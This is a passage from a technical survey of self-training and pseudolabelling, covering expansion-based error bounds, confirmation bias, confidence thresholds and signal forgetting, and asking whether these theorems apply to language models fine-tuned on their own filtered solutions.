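For the film reviews, they defined neighbours as paraphrases. A sample of real reviews contains almost no paraphrase pairs, so they generated the neighbours. A language model rewrote each review without the words "incredible" and "horrible", so the rule no longer covered it. GPT-4 then rewrote one sentence to include whichever of the two words the original had lacked. For example, the rule had mislabelled a review that called the film "an incredible burden". The new version called it "a horrible burden", which the rule labels correctly.

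The results for the reviews that the rule covers differ sharply between the two classes:

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's error | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Measured expansion | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Student's disagreement with teacher | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Predicted limit on student's error | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Student's error | 0.04 | 0.35 |

For negative reviews, the predicted limit on the student's error was below the teacher's error, and the student corrected most of the wrong labels. For positive reviews, expansion was lower, the limit was above the teacher's error, and the student ended up slightly worse than the rule. On reviews that the rule did not cover, the student's error was 0.16 for negative reviews (predicted limit 0.37) and 0.29 for positive ones (predicted limit 0.33).

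The agreement is encouraging but less exact than it looks. The table shows the student's worst errors across five runs. Its average accuracy on covered positive reviews rose slightly, from 67.1% to 69.1%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points between runs, so the experiment does not show that the student reliably got worse on them. The predicted limits are better read as estimates than as guarantees, because they leave out the term for inconsistency, which could only have raised them, and rely on an expansion factor that may be too high. The test also covers only one dataset with two classes, so it cannot show how closely measured expansion tracks correction in general.

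Lang and colleagues used the same data to criticise the earlier theory. The more general form of Wei and colleagues' theorem requires the correctly labelled neighbours of a wrongly labelled set to have more weight than the set itself. On the relative scale, that means a factor above $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. Negative reviews met this condition, with a measured factor of 0.17 where 0.12 was needed. Positive reviews did not, with 0.32 where 0.49 was needed, so the older theorem gives no limit on the error there, although it might with a different definition of neighbours. The newer bound does limit the error for positive reviews, but the limit is too high to guarantee any correction. The two theories therefore gave the same answer for each class on whether the student would beat its teacher.

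A further, practical objection is that the weights in Wei and colleagues' objective depend on $c$, which a developer would have to know before training. In Lang and colleagues' version, $c$ appears only in the bound, so a developer can train the student in the usual way and estimate the expansion afterwards.

The film-review student's representation also made it hard to copy its teacher, which was a rule about two words. Self-training usually lacks this advantage. When the teacher and student are the same kind of network, the student can reproduce all of the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones, and only its consistency between neighbours works against this.

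## Confirmation bias: how a self-training loop keeps its own errors

Confirmation bias occurs when a model's wrong predictions become training targets. A student that copies these wrong labels from its teacher grows more confident in them as training continues.

Tarvainen and Valpola (2017) already used the term "confirmation bias" for neural networks in *Mean teachers are better role models*. They attributed the problem to giving too much weight to targets the model generates itself. The loss for contradicting those targets then exceeds the loss for misclassifying a labelled example, and the model stops learning anything new.

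### The smallest case

Suppose a classifier must choose between classes A and B. For one input, the true class is B, but the teacher gives A a probability of 0.6, so the pseudolabel is A. The student's loss on this input is $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability it gives to A. This loss is lowest at $q=1$, so if nothing else constrains the student, it repeats the teacher's mistake with nearly 100% confidence instead of 60%.

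The rise happens step by step. Let $z=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ be the student's score for A. One step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes it to

$$z+\eta\,(1-q).$$

With $\eta=1$ and a student that starts as a copy of its teacher, $q$ rises from 0.60 to 0.69, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.83 in four steps. The formula does not include the true label, so the numbers would be the same if A were correct. Over a whole dataset, a sufficiently flexible student ends up with exactly the teacher's labels, and therefore the teacher's error rate.

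The rise in confidence comes from the hard label. If the target is instead the teacher's own 60/40 split, the loss is lowest at $q=0.6$, and the student reproduces the teacher's uncertainty along with its mistake. Many methods that use soft labels add a term that rewards confident predictions, which again makes the student more confident in the mistake.

Modern image methods differ slightly from this case because they take the pseudolabel from a lightly altered copy of an image and train on a heavily altered one. Mishra, Murugesan and colleagues (2024) showed in *Do not trust what you trust* that this makes little difference in practice. When the model predicts the same class for both copies, the loss reduces to minus the logarithm of the model's highest probability, called min-entropy. After some training, the two predictions matched for more than 80% of the unlabelled images in use. The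 slope of min-entropy is steepest when the model is least certain. At a probability of 0.55, it is about nine times as steep as that of ordinary entropy, so the model quickly becomes confident in its early guesses.

All three methods that Mishra and colleagues tested were more accurate than a model trained on the labelled images alone, but their confidence was less reliable. For one class of photographs, the highest raw scores for wrong classes rose from about 7.5 to nearly 12.5. A self-training loop can therefore improve on average while its remaining mistakes become harder to detect.

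### Errors that persist, errors that spread and signal that fades

A student that copies its teacher's labels remains wrong on exactly the inputs its teacher got wrong. Self-training can also make a model worse than its teacher, in two ways.

Errors spread when a student must label similar inputs alike and most of the pseudolabels on those inputs are wrong. For example, if the teacher mislabels 60 of 100 near-identical e-mails, a student that must give them all the same label fits the pseudolabels best by getting all 100 wrong, because that contradicts only 40 pseudolabels instead of 60. If the teacher had mislabeled only 10, the same student would have corrected all of them. This is why the expansion theorem needs a limit on the teacher's error in each class.

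True labels elsewhere in the data may not correct a model's errors on unlabelled examples. *Certainty Driven Consistency Loss on Multi-Teacher Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) points out that the next pass over the labelled data can correct a wrong prediction for a labelled example. But its unlabelled neighbours may keep the wrong prediction that the consistency penalty gave them, because they have no labels to correct it.

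Signal fades, by contrast, because a student trains on only a finite sample of its teacher's outputs and loses whatever the sample omits. Successive students gradually lose things that the first model had learned correctly. This can happen even if no single pseudolabel is badly wrong, and it does not make the student overconfident.

### How much damage it does in image classifiers

Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) measured the effect in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*. They worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and kept the labels for only 500 or 4,000 images. They trained a 13-layer network on the labelled images for ten epochs (passes through the data), then on all the images, replacing the pseudolabels after each epoch with the network's latest predicted probabilities. One penalty kept the network from putting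 every image in the same class, and another pushed each prediction towards a single class.

They then tested two changes. The first was mixup, an existing technique that trains on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportions. An image that is 70% cat and 30% truck gets the label "70% cat, 30% truck", so training rarely rewards completely confident predictions. The second was to put at least 16 truly labelled images in every training batch of 100. With 500 labelled images in total, an ordinary batch contains about one of them, so the pseudolabels dominate the loss.

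The table gives error rates in per cent on held-out images. CIFAR-100 is a similar collection with 100 classes.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudolabels | 52.44 | 11.40 | 48.54 |
| With 16 true labels per batch | 35.08 | 10.90 | 46.60 |
| With mixup | 32.10 | 7.16 | 41.80 |
| With both | 13.68 | 6.90 | 38.78 |

A network trained only on the 500 labelled images had an error of 43.64%, so plain self-training probably did harm there. The comparison is rough because that figure comes from different test images and from training with stronger augmentation. With 4,000 labels, training on the labelled images alone gave an error of 19.26%, and even plain self-training did much better. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) likewise found that confirmation bias worsens as labels become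 scarcer, and suggests that most of the overfitting to wrong pseudolabels happens early in training.

Arazo and colleagues also tracked confidence in wrong predictions directly. For every image that the network got wrong, they computed

$$-\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}\log h_c(x),$$

where $h_c(x)$ is the predicted probability of class $c$ and $C$ is the number of classes, and averaged the results. With ten classes, the value is 2.3 if the network spreads its probability evenly and 6.1 if it puts 99% on one class. The average rose dramatically during plain self-training. Mixup lowered it, and so, with 500 labels, did the extra true labels.

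The remedy needs some tuning. With 500 labels, raising the minimum number of true labels per batch from 16 to 64 increased the error from 13.68% to 19.40%. A different network, with about half as many parameters, had an error of 29.50% under the same recipe because it fitted wrong pseudolabels without properly learning the true labels. Dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and random colour changes reduced that error to 10.94%.

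Tarvainen and Valpola tried to improve the targets instead. In their method, Mean Teacher, the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's weights over recent training steps. With 250 labelled photographs of house numbers, Mean Teacher had an error rate of 4.35%, compared with 9.69% for an earlier method in which the network was its own teacher.

### What a confidence threshold can and cannot catch

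The usual defence is the confidence threshold, $\tau$. With it, the loss on an unlabelled input $x$ becomes

$$\mathbf 1\Big[\max_k p_k(x)\ge\tau\Big]\cdot\big(-\log q_{\tilde y}(x)\big).$$

Here $p_k(x)$ is the model's predicted probability of class $k$ when it assigns the label, $\tilde y$ is the resulting pseudolabel, and $q_{\tilde y}(x)$ is the student's predicted probability for that label. *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) lists three common versions: FixMatch uses one fixed threshold, FlexMatch uses a separate threshold for each class, and FreeMatch uses thresholds that adapt during training. These methods work well in practice, although Kurbucz (2026) notes in *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* that their theoretical justification is heuristic.

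A threshold works if the model is calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time. At most 5% of the labels accepted at a threshold of 0.95 are then wrong. But if a model is wrong on 20% of inputs and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.99, the same threshold accepts every label, including the 20% that are wrong.

Self-training tends to make a calibrated model overconfident. As Li and Qin (2026) explain in *Are We Overconfident in Models and Results*, fitting hard pseudolabels drives confidence towards 1 whether or not the labels are correct, and this cannot be detected from confidence alone. The confidence threshold is most useful in the first rounds and becomes less useful as training continues. Treating a language model's most common answer as correct relies on the same kind of filter.

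One possible remedy is to use evidence other than confidence. Li and Qin's system marks organs and tumours in medical scans using a network with two output branches, and it accepts a label only if confidence is high and the branches agree. They warn that a teacher whose weights are a smoothed copy of the student's, as in Mean Teacher, makes predictions very similar to the student's and so may not expose the student's errors. With 10% of the scans labelled, the system's median overlap with the correct outline was 81.08% for the pancreas, compared with 79.22% for the best competing method. For brain tumours it was 85.27%, slightly below a competing method's 85.71%. The system has several other new components, so we cannot tell from these scores how much the agreement check contributed.

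Another approach is to separate the part of the network that produces pseudolabels from the part that learns from them. Amini and colleagues describe a method with two output layers on a shared network. One layer makes the predictions and the other is trained on the pseudolabels, which limits how much errors build up.

### Why the starting point decides

Some errors are systematic. For example, a classifier may rely on a spurious feature, one that correlates with the label in its training data but has no real connection to it. In *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020) analysed the case where the labelled data contain this misleading correlation and the unlabelled data do not. They proved that self-training can remove the classifier's bias completely if the classifier starts out accurate enough, even though every pseudolabel reflects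 that bias.

Their classifier adds $w_1^\top x_1$, from the real signal, to $w_2^\top x_2$, from the spurious feature, and predicts the sign of the total. The self-training loss, $\exp(-|w^\top x|)$, is small when the total is far from zero, meaning the prediction is confident. Minimising it is equivalent to assigning new pseudolabels after every training step.

A simplified example shows both outcomes. Suppose the spurious feature adds either $+1$ or $-1$ to the total, at random.

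- If the signal contributes 3, the total is 4 or 2, and the average loss is $(e^{-4}+e^{-2})/2\approx0.077$. Without the spurious feature, the loss would be $e^{-3}\approx0.050$. Training reduces the weight on the spurious feature.
- If the signal contributes 0, the total is $+1$ or $-1$, and the loss is $e^{-1}\approx0.37$. Without the spurious feature, it would be 1. Training increases the weight, because even a meaningless feature makes the prediction more confident.

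The bias shrinks when examples with a strong signal dominate, and a good initial classifier supplies many of them. The main theorem assumes that the initial classifier is decently accurate and makes limited use of the spurious feature, and that the signal's values form well-separated clusters with smooth edges. Under these assumptions, training reduces the weight on the spurious feature below any chosen $\varepsilon$ in a number of steps proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

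High initial accuracy is not enough without the condition on the clusters. If the model's predictions are already extremely confident on nearly all examples, the loss on those examples is almost flat and they barely affect the weights. A small group of examples with uncertain predictions can then increase the model's reliance on the spurious feature while overall accuracy is still high.

Chen and colleagues also tested neural networks, which their theorem does not cover. They coloured handwritten digits so that colour usually matched the digit in the labelled set but was random in the unlabelled set. When colour matched the digit 95% of the time, self-training raised accuracy on randomly coloured digits from 82% to 91%. When it matched 97% of the time, the first classifier relied more on colour, and self-training lowered accuracy from 72% to 67%. A small difference in the first classifier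 was therefore enough to reverse the effect of self-training, although the experiment does not show exactly where the reversal occurs. In photographs of celebrities, where hair colour perfectly predicted gender in the labelled set only, self-training raised accuracy from 81% to 88%.

The length of each round also matters. Chen and colleagues found that assigning new labels after every step could reach better accuracy than training longer on fixed labels, in the same computing time, and suggested more rounds with fewer epochs in each. *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026) reports a stronger effect in speech models. With 50 epochs between rounds of labelling, the F1 score of the pseudolabels for emphasis, which combines precision and recall, fell in one case from about 0.45 to 0.24, but it remained stable with 10 epochs.

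### Denoising and signal forgetting

More rounds are not always better, even when they are well chosen. In *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, Wu, Yang and Sun (2026) worked out why for a model simple enough to solve exactly, a linear regression that predicts a number from $p$ features using $n$ examples per round, with $p$ larger than $n$. Such a model is overparameterised, meaning that many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly, and the method picks the smallest.

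The first model, $\hat\beta_0$, learns from true labels that contain random noise. In every later round $t$:

1. Draw $n$ new inputs, $X_t$.
2. Label them with the previous model, without adding noise: $Y_t=X_t\hat\beta_{t-1}$.
3. Fit a new model $\hat\beta_t$ to these labels, and discard the old one.

With at least as many examples as features, each student would copy its teacher exactly, as in the two-class case. With fewer examples, it can copy only part of the teacher. If there are 1,000 features and 500 examples, the examples span only 500 of the 1,000 directions, so the student matches the teacher's coefficients in those directions and sets the rest to zero.

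Each round of refitting removes noise faster than signal if the inputs vary strongly along the signal's direction, because almost every sample covers that direction well. Noise from the first fit is spread over all directions, and each round removes part of it.

Wu and colleagues give exact formulas, in the limit of very large $n$ and $p$, for inputs with variance $s$ in one direction (the spike) and variance 1 in all others. The true coefficients point along the spike and have squared length $r^2$. The noise in the original labels has variance $\sigma^2$, and $\tau=p/n-1$. The expected squared error after round $t$ is $B_t+V_t$, where

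$$B_t=r^2s\left(1-\Big(\frac{s}{s+\tau}\Big)^{t+1}\right)^2$$

is the systematic error from lost signal. The stochastic error, which comes from noise and random sampling, is

$$V_0=\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau}+\frac{\tau s\,r^2}{(s+\tau)^2},\qquad V_t=\frac{V_{t-1}}{1+\tau}+\tau r^2\frac{s^{2t+1}}{(s+\tau)^{2t+2}} .$$

Each round divides the old stochastic error by $1+\tau$ and adds a little new error from the fresh sample.

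Take $s=25$, $\tau=1$ (twice as many features as examples) and $r^2=\sigma^2=1$. The signal then keeps a fraction $25/26$ of its strength at each fit, while the inherited stochastic error halves. After the first round of self-training, $B_1=25\,(1-(25/26)^2)^2\approx0.14$ and $V_1\approx1.037/2+25^3/26^4\approx0.55$. Continuing in this way gives the following values, each rounded separately:

| Round | Systematic error | Stochastic error | Total error |
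|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (true labels) | 0.04 | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 0.08 | 1.18 |

The total error follows a U-shaped curve. The best time to stop is after round 2, when the error is 43% below its starting value. By round 5 the model is worse than the one trained on noisy true labels. With more rounds, the total error approaches $r^2s=25$, the error of a model that predicts zero for every input.

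With several spikes, each part of the signal fades at its own rate. A direction with variance 25 still has 79% of its strength after round 5, and one with variance 2 has only 9%. Weak but real patterns therefore disappear along with the noise, long before strong ones do. If the spike is very strong, self-training removes noise with negligible loss of signal over any fixed number of rounds.

The curve has no U shape when all directions have equal variance, because signal and noise then fade at the same rate. With $\tau=1$, every round lowers the error if $r^2$ is below $2\sigma^2$ and raises it if $r^2$ is above. With $r^2=\sigma^2=1$, for example, the error falls from 1.5 towards 1, but only because predicting zero for everything is better than the noisy first fit.

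Choosing when to stop normally requires a separate set of true labels. Wu and colleagues derived a way to estimate the error after each round with no labels beyond the noisy ones used for the first fit. The estimate combines the original training data with the inputs drawn in later rounds, and they proved that it becomes accurate as the amount of data grows. It applies only to this regression.

They also looked for the same curve in a deep network, ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10. They replaced a share of the first 10,000 labels with random errors, then trained a new network from scratch in each of four rounds, each time on new images labelled by the previous network. With 40% of the labels corrupted, the error fell from 47.7% to 43.6% in round 2 and then rose to 45.0%. With 80% corrupted, it fell in every round, as the theory predicts when noise dominates. These results are suggestive, but four rounds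 on one dataset are not enough to show that deep networks lose signal for the same reason as the regression.

The formulas assume a linear model, normally distributed inputs, new inputs in every round and no true labels after the first round. A network that learns new features as it trains might preserve weak signals better than a linear model would, or lose them faster. The regression also has no filter, so each student trains on everything its teacher produces. Wu and colleagues leave nonlinear models and filtered pseudolabels as open problems.

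## Whether the expansion argument applies to generated solutions

Wei and colleagues proved their expansion theorem for classifiers, not for models that write out solutions in several steps. Using the theorem to explain filtered fine-tuning would first require defining a neighbour, a class and a wrong label for such solutions, then checking each premise again under those definitions.

One word problem can serve as an example throughout. Alice has 12 apples, which is 5 less than Bob has. How many does Bob have? The answer is 17, but a model that treats "less than" as an instruction to subtract will answer 7. Children often make this mistake. *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving* (2024) found the same bias in almost all the models it tested, including GPT-4 Turbo, and step-by-step reasoning usually made it stronger. Newer models may no longer make the mistake,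 but it is simple enough to follow through every premise of the expansion argument.

Suppose the model only has to choose between two classes, adding and subtracting. Of the questions that need addition, 12% contain "less than". The model subtracts on all of these and adds on the rest.

- If the misread questions have many neighbours that the model gets right, such as "Bob has 5 more apples than Alice", a consistent student can repair the error. With an expansion factor of 6, a perfectly consistent student that fits the pseudolabels as well as the true labels do leaves at most $12\%/(6-1)=2.4\%$ of the class uncorrected.
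- If the only neighbours are wordings that the model also misreads, such as "5 fewer than" and "5 below", the misread questions form a closed group. Its neighbourhood is no larger than the group itself, so the expansion factor is 1. A student can then be perfectly consistent, match every pseudolabel and stay wrong on the whole 12%.

### What counts as a neighbour

Paraphrases are the nearest equivalent of cropped or recoloured images, and Lang and colleagues used them for film reviews. But every paraphrase of the question about Alice keeps the numbers 12 and 5, so no chain of paraphrases connects it to a question about 30 and 8. Expansion can therefore spread a correct answer only among rewordings of the same question.

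Linking all questions that need the same method gives much larger neighbourhoods. The label then has to be the method, because the final answers differ. A student could choose the right operation and still get the arithmetic wrong, which would not be an error under this version of the theorem.

Neighbours could be solutions instead of questions. *Self-Evolving Algorithm-Design Agents* (2026) defines neighbourhoods by edit distance, the number of changes that turn one text into another. It gives a condition under which training on one generated algorithm makes a nearby one more likely, but the condition doesn't address whether either algorithm is correct. Two edits turn "12 + 5 = 17" into "12 − 5 = 7", so training on the correct solution might also raise the probability of the wrong one.

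### Similar questions with different answers

Separation requires that neighbours rarely belong to different classes. Changing "less" to "more" in the question about Alice changes the number of apples Bob has from 17 to 7. A definition based on wording would make these two questions neighbours, and a student that gave both the same answer would get at least one wrong.

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, built a test from pairs like this. Twelve PhD students wrote two slightly edited versions of each of 279 difficult competition problems. Both versions have a different answer from the original, but the original method still works on only one of them. One original problem asks for the chance that three people chosen at random from ten at a round table sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In one edited version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the question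 is the chance that each sits next to the person who presents after them, which is 1/36.

Such problems have very similar embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Huang, Guo and colleagues used embeddings to search for the original of each problem whose method had changed, and the original almost always ranked first among all 279. Neighbourhoods based on embeddings would therefore link questions that need different methods.

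Models also confuse them. The reasoning model o1-mini solved 94.3% of the original problems, 95.0% of the edited problems that could be solved by the same method, and 78.5% of those that needed a different one. The last group is also harder, which explains part of the drop. Huang, Guo and colleagues inspected 20 errors by hand and attributed about 40% of them to memorised methods or assumptions. *ReverseMath* (2026), which tests models on inverted problems, likewise links most failures to added difficulty and some to models repeating the original answer.

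Better models would make fewer of these mistakes, but they would not restore separation, which depends on the questions and on the definition of a neighbour. If one question in ten has a neighbour with a different answer and the expansion factor is 6, the separation term adds 24 percentage points to Wei and colleagues' bound on the student's error.

Neighbours therefore have to share a meaning, and even deliberate paraphrases may not. *FormInv* (2026) measures whether models judge a mathematical statement the same way after a rewording meant to preserve its meaning. An audit found faults in 7 of the 15 items that varied connectives, with phrases such as "precisely if".

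### Consistency without a penalty

Wei and colleagues penalise the student for labelling neighbours differently. Filtered fine-tuning has no such penalty, so the loss on an accepted solution is the same whether or not the model would solve a paraphrase of its question. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, see this as a general weakness in language model training, which specifies the right output for one input at a time. They argue that developers should optimise consistency across inputs directly.

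Without a penalty, consistency has to come from what the model learned in pretraining. Lang and colleagues' film-review student got it from its pretrained representation of text. In mathematics, this consistency is incomplete. In *FormInv*, a Claude Sonnet model failed on 16.7% of the items that reversed a comparison, such as rewriting $\sqrt{x}\ge 0$ as $0\le\sqrt{x}$. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, failed on none of these, but it sometimes rejected "0 is divisible by n", which is equivalent to the true statement "n divides 0".

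This is probably the weakest point in the analogy. If the model solves the "more than" wording and fails the "less than" wording, it is inconsistent on the questions that need repair. Training on the solved wording helps only if it also leads the model to treat the two alike. That may happen if the model represents them similarly, so that a change in how it handles one also affects the other. A developer can also teach the model to treat them alike by pairing each accepted solution with several paraphrases of its question. Neither helps if the model misreads every wording, because it is then consistently wrong and has no correct solution to learn from.

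### Many correct solutions to one question

In the theorem, each input has exactly one true label, but a word problem has many correct solutions. One might compute 12 + 5 directly, and another might write $B-5=12$ and solve for $B$. If the label were the full text of the solution, these two would count as disagreeing, and so would almost any two samples from the same model.

Comparing only the final answers solves this, but it puts unrelated questions in the same class. The class of questions whose answer is 17 would include problems about apples, angles and train times. Paraphrasing does not connect them, so the class does not expand.

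Lang and colleagues' results also hold when classes are divided into families of closely related questions with the same label. The limit on the teacher's error then applies to each family separately. The "less than" questions could form their own family, and the teacher is wrong on all of them.

### Teacher error before and after filtering

The theorem of Wei and colleagues requires the teacher to be wrong on less than a third of each class. Language models often start with a much higher error rate. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model solved 7.8% of a set of logic puzzles, and training on its own output, without known answers, raised this only to 8.4%. A 4-billion-parameter model improved by 31.2% relative to its starting accuracy. The paper puts the minimum starting accuracy for these puzzles at roughly 30%, although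 it tested too few model sizes to locate such a threshold precisely. This is still far below the 67% accuracy that the theorem would require of unfiltered answers.

After filtering, the student trains only on accepted solutions, so the error rate that matters is the fraction of those that are wrong. Suppose 20% of a model's solutions are correct, and a verifier accepts 90% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. Accepted correct solutions then make up $0.9\times20\%=18\%$ of all samples, and accepted wrong ones make up $0.05\times80\%=4\%$. About $4/22\approx18\%$ of the accepted solutions are wrong, which is within the limit.

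Accepted solutions can meet the limit on average and still violate it for one kind of question. An answer key rejects 7 as the answer to the "less than" question, but a filter that accepts the model's most frequent answer would accept it. The theorem would also need accepted solutions for more than two thirds of the questions in every class.

### The best possible student and the trained one

The theorem describes the student that minimises the objective $\mathcal L$ over all possible inputs. Filtered fine-tuning minimises a different loss, often for only a few passes over the data.

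Part of the guarantee survives this, because $\mathcal L(G)$ limits the error of every classifier $G$, including one whose training stopped early. Take a teacher with a 10% error and an expansion factor of 6. If the student disagrees with the teacher on 12% of questions and is inconsistent on 1%, its error is at most

$$1.4\times12\%+2.4\times1\%-10\%=9.2\%.$$

If the student is inconsistent on 3% of questions, the limit rises to 14%, which is above the teacher's error, so a few inconsistent answers are enough to remove the guarantee. To apply the guarantee to generated solutions, a developer would also need to know the expansion factor of the questions and the student's inconsistency on unseen questions.

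Training may be unable to reach the best student. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a negative result in which models can carry out certain procedures but cannot internalise them by fine-tuning on written records of the reasoning steps.

### Questions with no accepted solution

Coverage expansion fits filtered fine-tuning much better than pseudolabel correction does. Questions with no accepted solution correspond to the inputs that the teacher left unlabelled, and developers hope that training on the solved questions will help the model solve the rest.

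A reliable answer key makes the theory simpler, because nearly all the labels in the training set are correct. Within one class, let $d$ be the share of solved questions that the student still gets wrong after training, and let $\rho$ be the share of unsolved questions on which the student is inconsistent.

1. Suppose the student is consistent but wrong on a share $p$ of the unsolved questions.
2. By expansion with factor $c$, the neighbours of these questions make up more than $cp$ of the solved ones, unless $p$ is at most the minimum size $q$.
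3. The student gives those neighbours the same wrong label, so $cp$ is less than $d$.

Adding the inconsistent questions gives

$$\text{error on unsolved questions}\;\le\;\rho+\max\{q,\,d/c\},$$

which is also what Lang and colleagues' bound becomes as the teacher's error approaches zero. With $d=2\%$, $c=0.5$, $q=1\%$ and $\rho=5\%$, the limit is 9%.

Suppose the solved questions are the "more than" wordings and the unsolved ones are the "less than" wordings. Before training, the model is inconsistent on every unsolved question, so $\rho$ is 100% and the bound is useless. If fine-tuning on the solved wordings reduces $\rho$ to 5%, the model gets at least 91% of the unsolved questions right without training on any solutions to them. The theorem explains why this transfer would work, but it gives no reason to expect fine-tuning to reduce $\rho$.

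Stricter filters can make the transfer harder. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) applies the same bounds to a strong model trained on a weaker model's filtered labels. As the filtering threshold rises, the labelled set shrinks and the unlabelled set grows, and the two can become too different for the assumption to hold.

### Overlap density

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) describes which examples could provide the link. It also studies a strong model trained on a weak model's labels. In this account, an input may contain an easy pattern, which both models can use, a hard pattern, which only the strong model can use, or both. Overlap density is the share of inputs that contain both. The weak model labels these overlapping inputs correctly using the easy pattern, and the strong model can learn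 what the hard pattern means from those labels. It can then handle inputs that contain only the hard pattern.

An overlapping word problem might say, "Alice has 12 apples, 5 less than Bob, so Bob has 5 more than she does." A model that misreads the first phrase can still get 17 from the second. Its accepted solution then connects "less than" with addition.

The theorem adapts Lang and colleagues' framework. For two classes, let $e$ be the weak model's error on inputs with only the hard pattern, and $d$ the share of those inputs on which the two models disagree. Let $s$ be the share of correctly labelled overlapping inputs on which the strong model agrees with the weak one and is consistent. The strong model's error on the hard inputs is then at most

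$$e+d-2c\,e\,s .$$

Suppose $e=50\%$, $d=40\%$, $s=90\%$ and $c=0.8$. By expansion, the strong model corrects at least $0.8\times90\%=72\%$ of the weak model's mistakes, or 36% of the hard inputs. This leaves at most $50\%-36\%=14\%$ of the hard inputs with uncorrected mistakes, and at most $40\%-36\%=4\%$ where a disagreement could be a new mistake. The strong model is therefore wrong on at most $14\%+4\%=18\%$ of the hard inputs, on which the weak model was only guessing.

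Shin and colleagues tested the idea on 19 language datasets, with the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 as the weak model and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as the strong one. They trained only linear classifiers on the models' internal representations. Because the overlapping inputs aren't known in advance, they had to estimate which ones they were. They classed an input as hard-only if the weak model had low confidence on it, and as overlapping if the weak model was confident but the input resembled the hard-only ones. They then varied the share of overlapping inputs in the training set from 0% to 100%.

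Accuracy generally rose with that share. In the best cases, the strong model was nearly as accurate as one trained on true labels. In others, its accuracy stayed near or fell below the weak model's, which Shin and colleagues attribute to too few overlapping inputs or unreliable detection. In a synthetic test, they started with 100 easy-only and 100 hard-only inputs and added overlapping ones five at a time. Most of the gain over the weak model came on hard-only inputs, as the theory predicts, though the synthetic data was built to contain the two patterns.

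These experiments involve classification and two different models, a teacher and a stronger student. When a model trains on its own solutions, there is no stronger student to learn a pattern that the teacher did not learn, so the model must already represent the hard pattern somewhere, even if its usual answers don't reflect it.

### Reasoning chains as pseudolabels

Two methods from 2026 apply semi-supervised learning to written reasoning directly. He, Liu and Sanchez (2026), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision*, treat a chain of reasoning and its final answer together as the pseudolabel. Their method, Semi-CoT, samples $K$ chains for a question with no known answer and measures how much the final answers differ:

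$$H=-\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_a p_a\log p_a ,$$

where $p_a$ is the share of chains that end in answer $a$. $H$ is 0 if all the answers agree and 1 if they all differ. Semi-CoT keeps questions with a low $H$ and uses a chain that leads to the majority answer.

On four sets of arithmetic and algebra problems, between 91% and 100% of Semi-CoT's accepted answers were correct, so their error was well below a third. Semi-CoT puts the accepted chains into the prompt as worked examples, which raised accuracy by 2 percentage points on one set and by 1 on another, left it at 100% on a third and lowered it slightly on the fourth. Because Semi-CoT does not fine-tune the model, these results cannot show whether a student would correct the wrong pseudolabels.

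Filtering by agreement also does little to remove systematic errors. If the model answers 7 in nine of ten samples and 17 in the other, $H$ is about 0.14, compared with 0.30 for an even split between the two. A filter that rejects the even split may well accept 7, even if 7 is wrong.

Kato, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels*, do fine-tune the model. They trained a verifier on a model's solutions to 200 problems with known answers, then ran it on solutions to 100,000 problems without answers. They kept the 2,911 solutions that the verifier most confidently judged correct and trained the solver on these and the 200 labelled problems. The solver and verifier started from the same half-billion-parameter model.

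| Training | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| None | 25.2% |
| 200 labelled problems | 26.6% |
| 200 labelled problems and 2,911 filtered solutions | 30.1% |
| 3,000 labelled problems | 30.6% |

The filter accepted solutions to fewer than 3% of the unlabelled problems, far below the two-thirds coverage that Wei and colleagues' theorem requires. Coverage expansion could explain the gain, but Kato and colleagues did not measure expansion or consistency, and the small model may instead have learned to write solutions in a more useful form. With 500 test problems, each figure has a sampling error of about 2 points. The method also needed more labelled data than the 200 known answers, because Kato and colleagues used another 500 labelled problems to decide when to stop training.

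### Theorems for models that generate text

No published theorem appears to prove an expansion guarantee for a model that generates its solutions token by token. The nearest results use consistency without expansion. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) uses consistency this way to derive a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (Mohri, Schneider and Wu, 2025) contains the theorem closest to the setting of filtered fine-tuning, and its models assign probabilities to whole sequences of tokens.

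They call a model coherent if it gives a question and its paraphrase the same distribution over outputs. Starting from a model $\pi_0$, they find the coherent model $\hat\pi$ that is closest to it. If the ideal model $\pi^\star$ is itself coherent and belongs to the set of allowed models, then

$$B(\pi^\star\,\Vert\,\hat\pi)\;\le\;B(\pi^\star\,\Vert\,\pi_0)-B(\hat\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_0),$$

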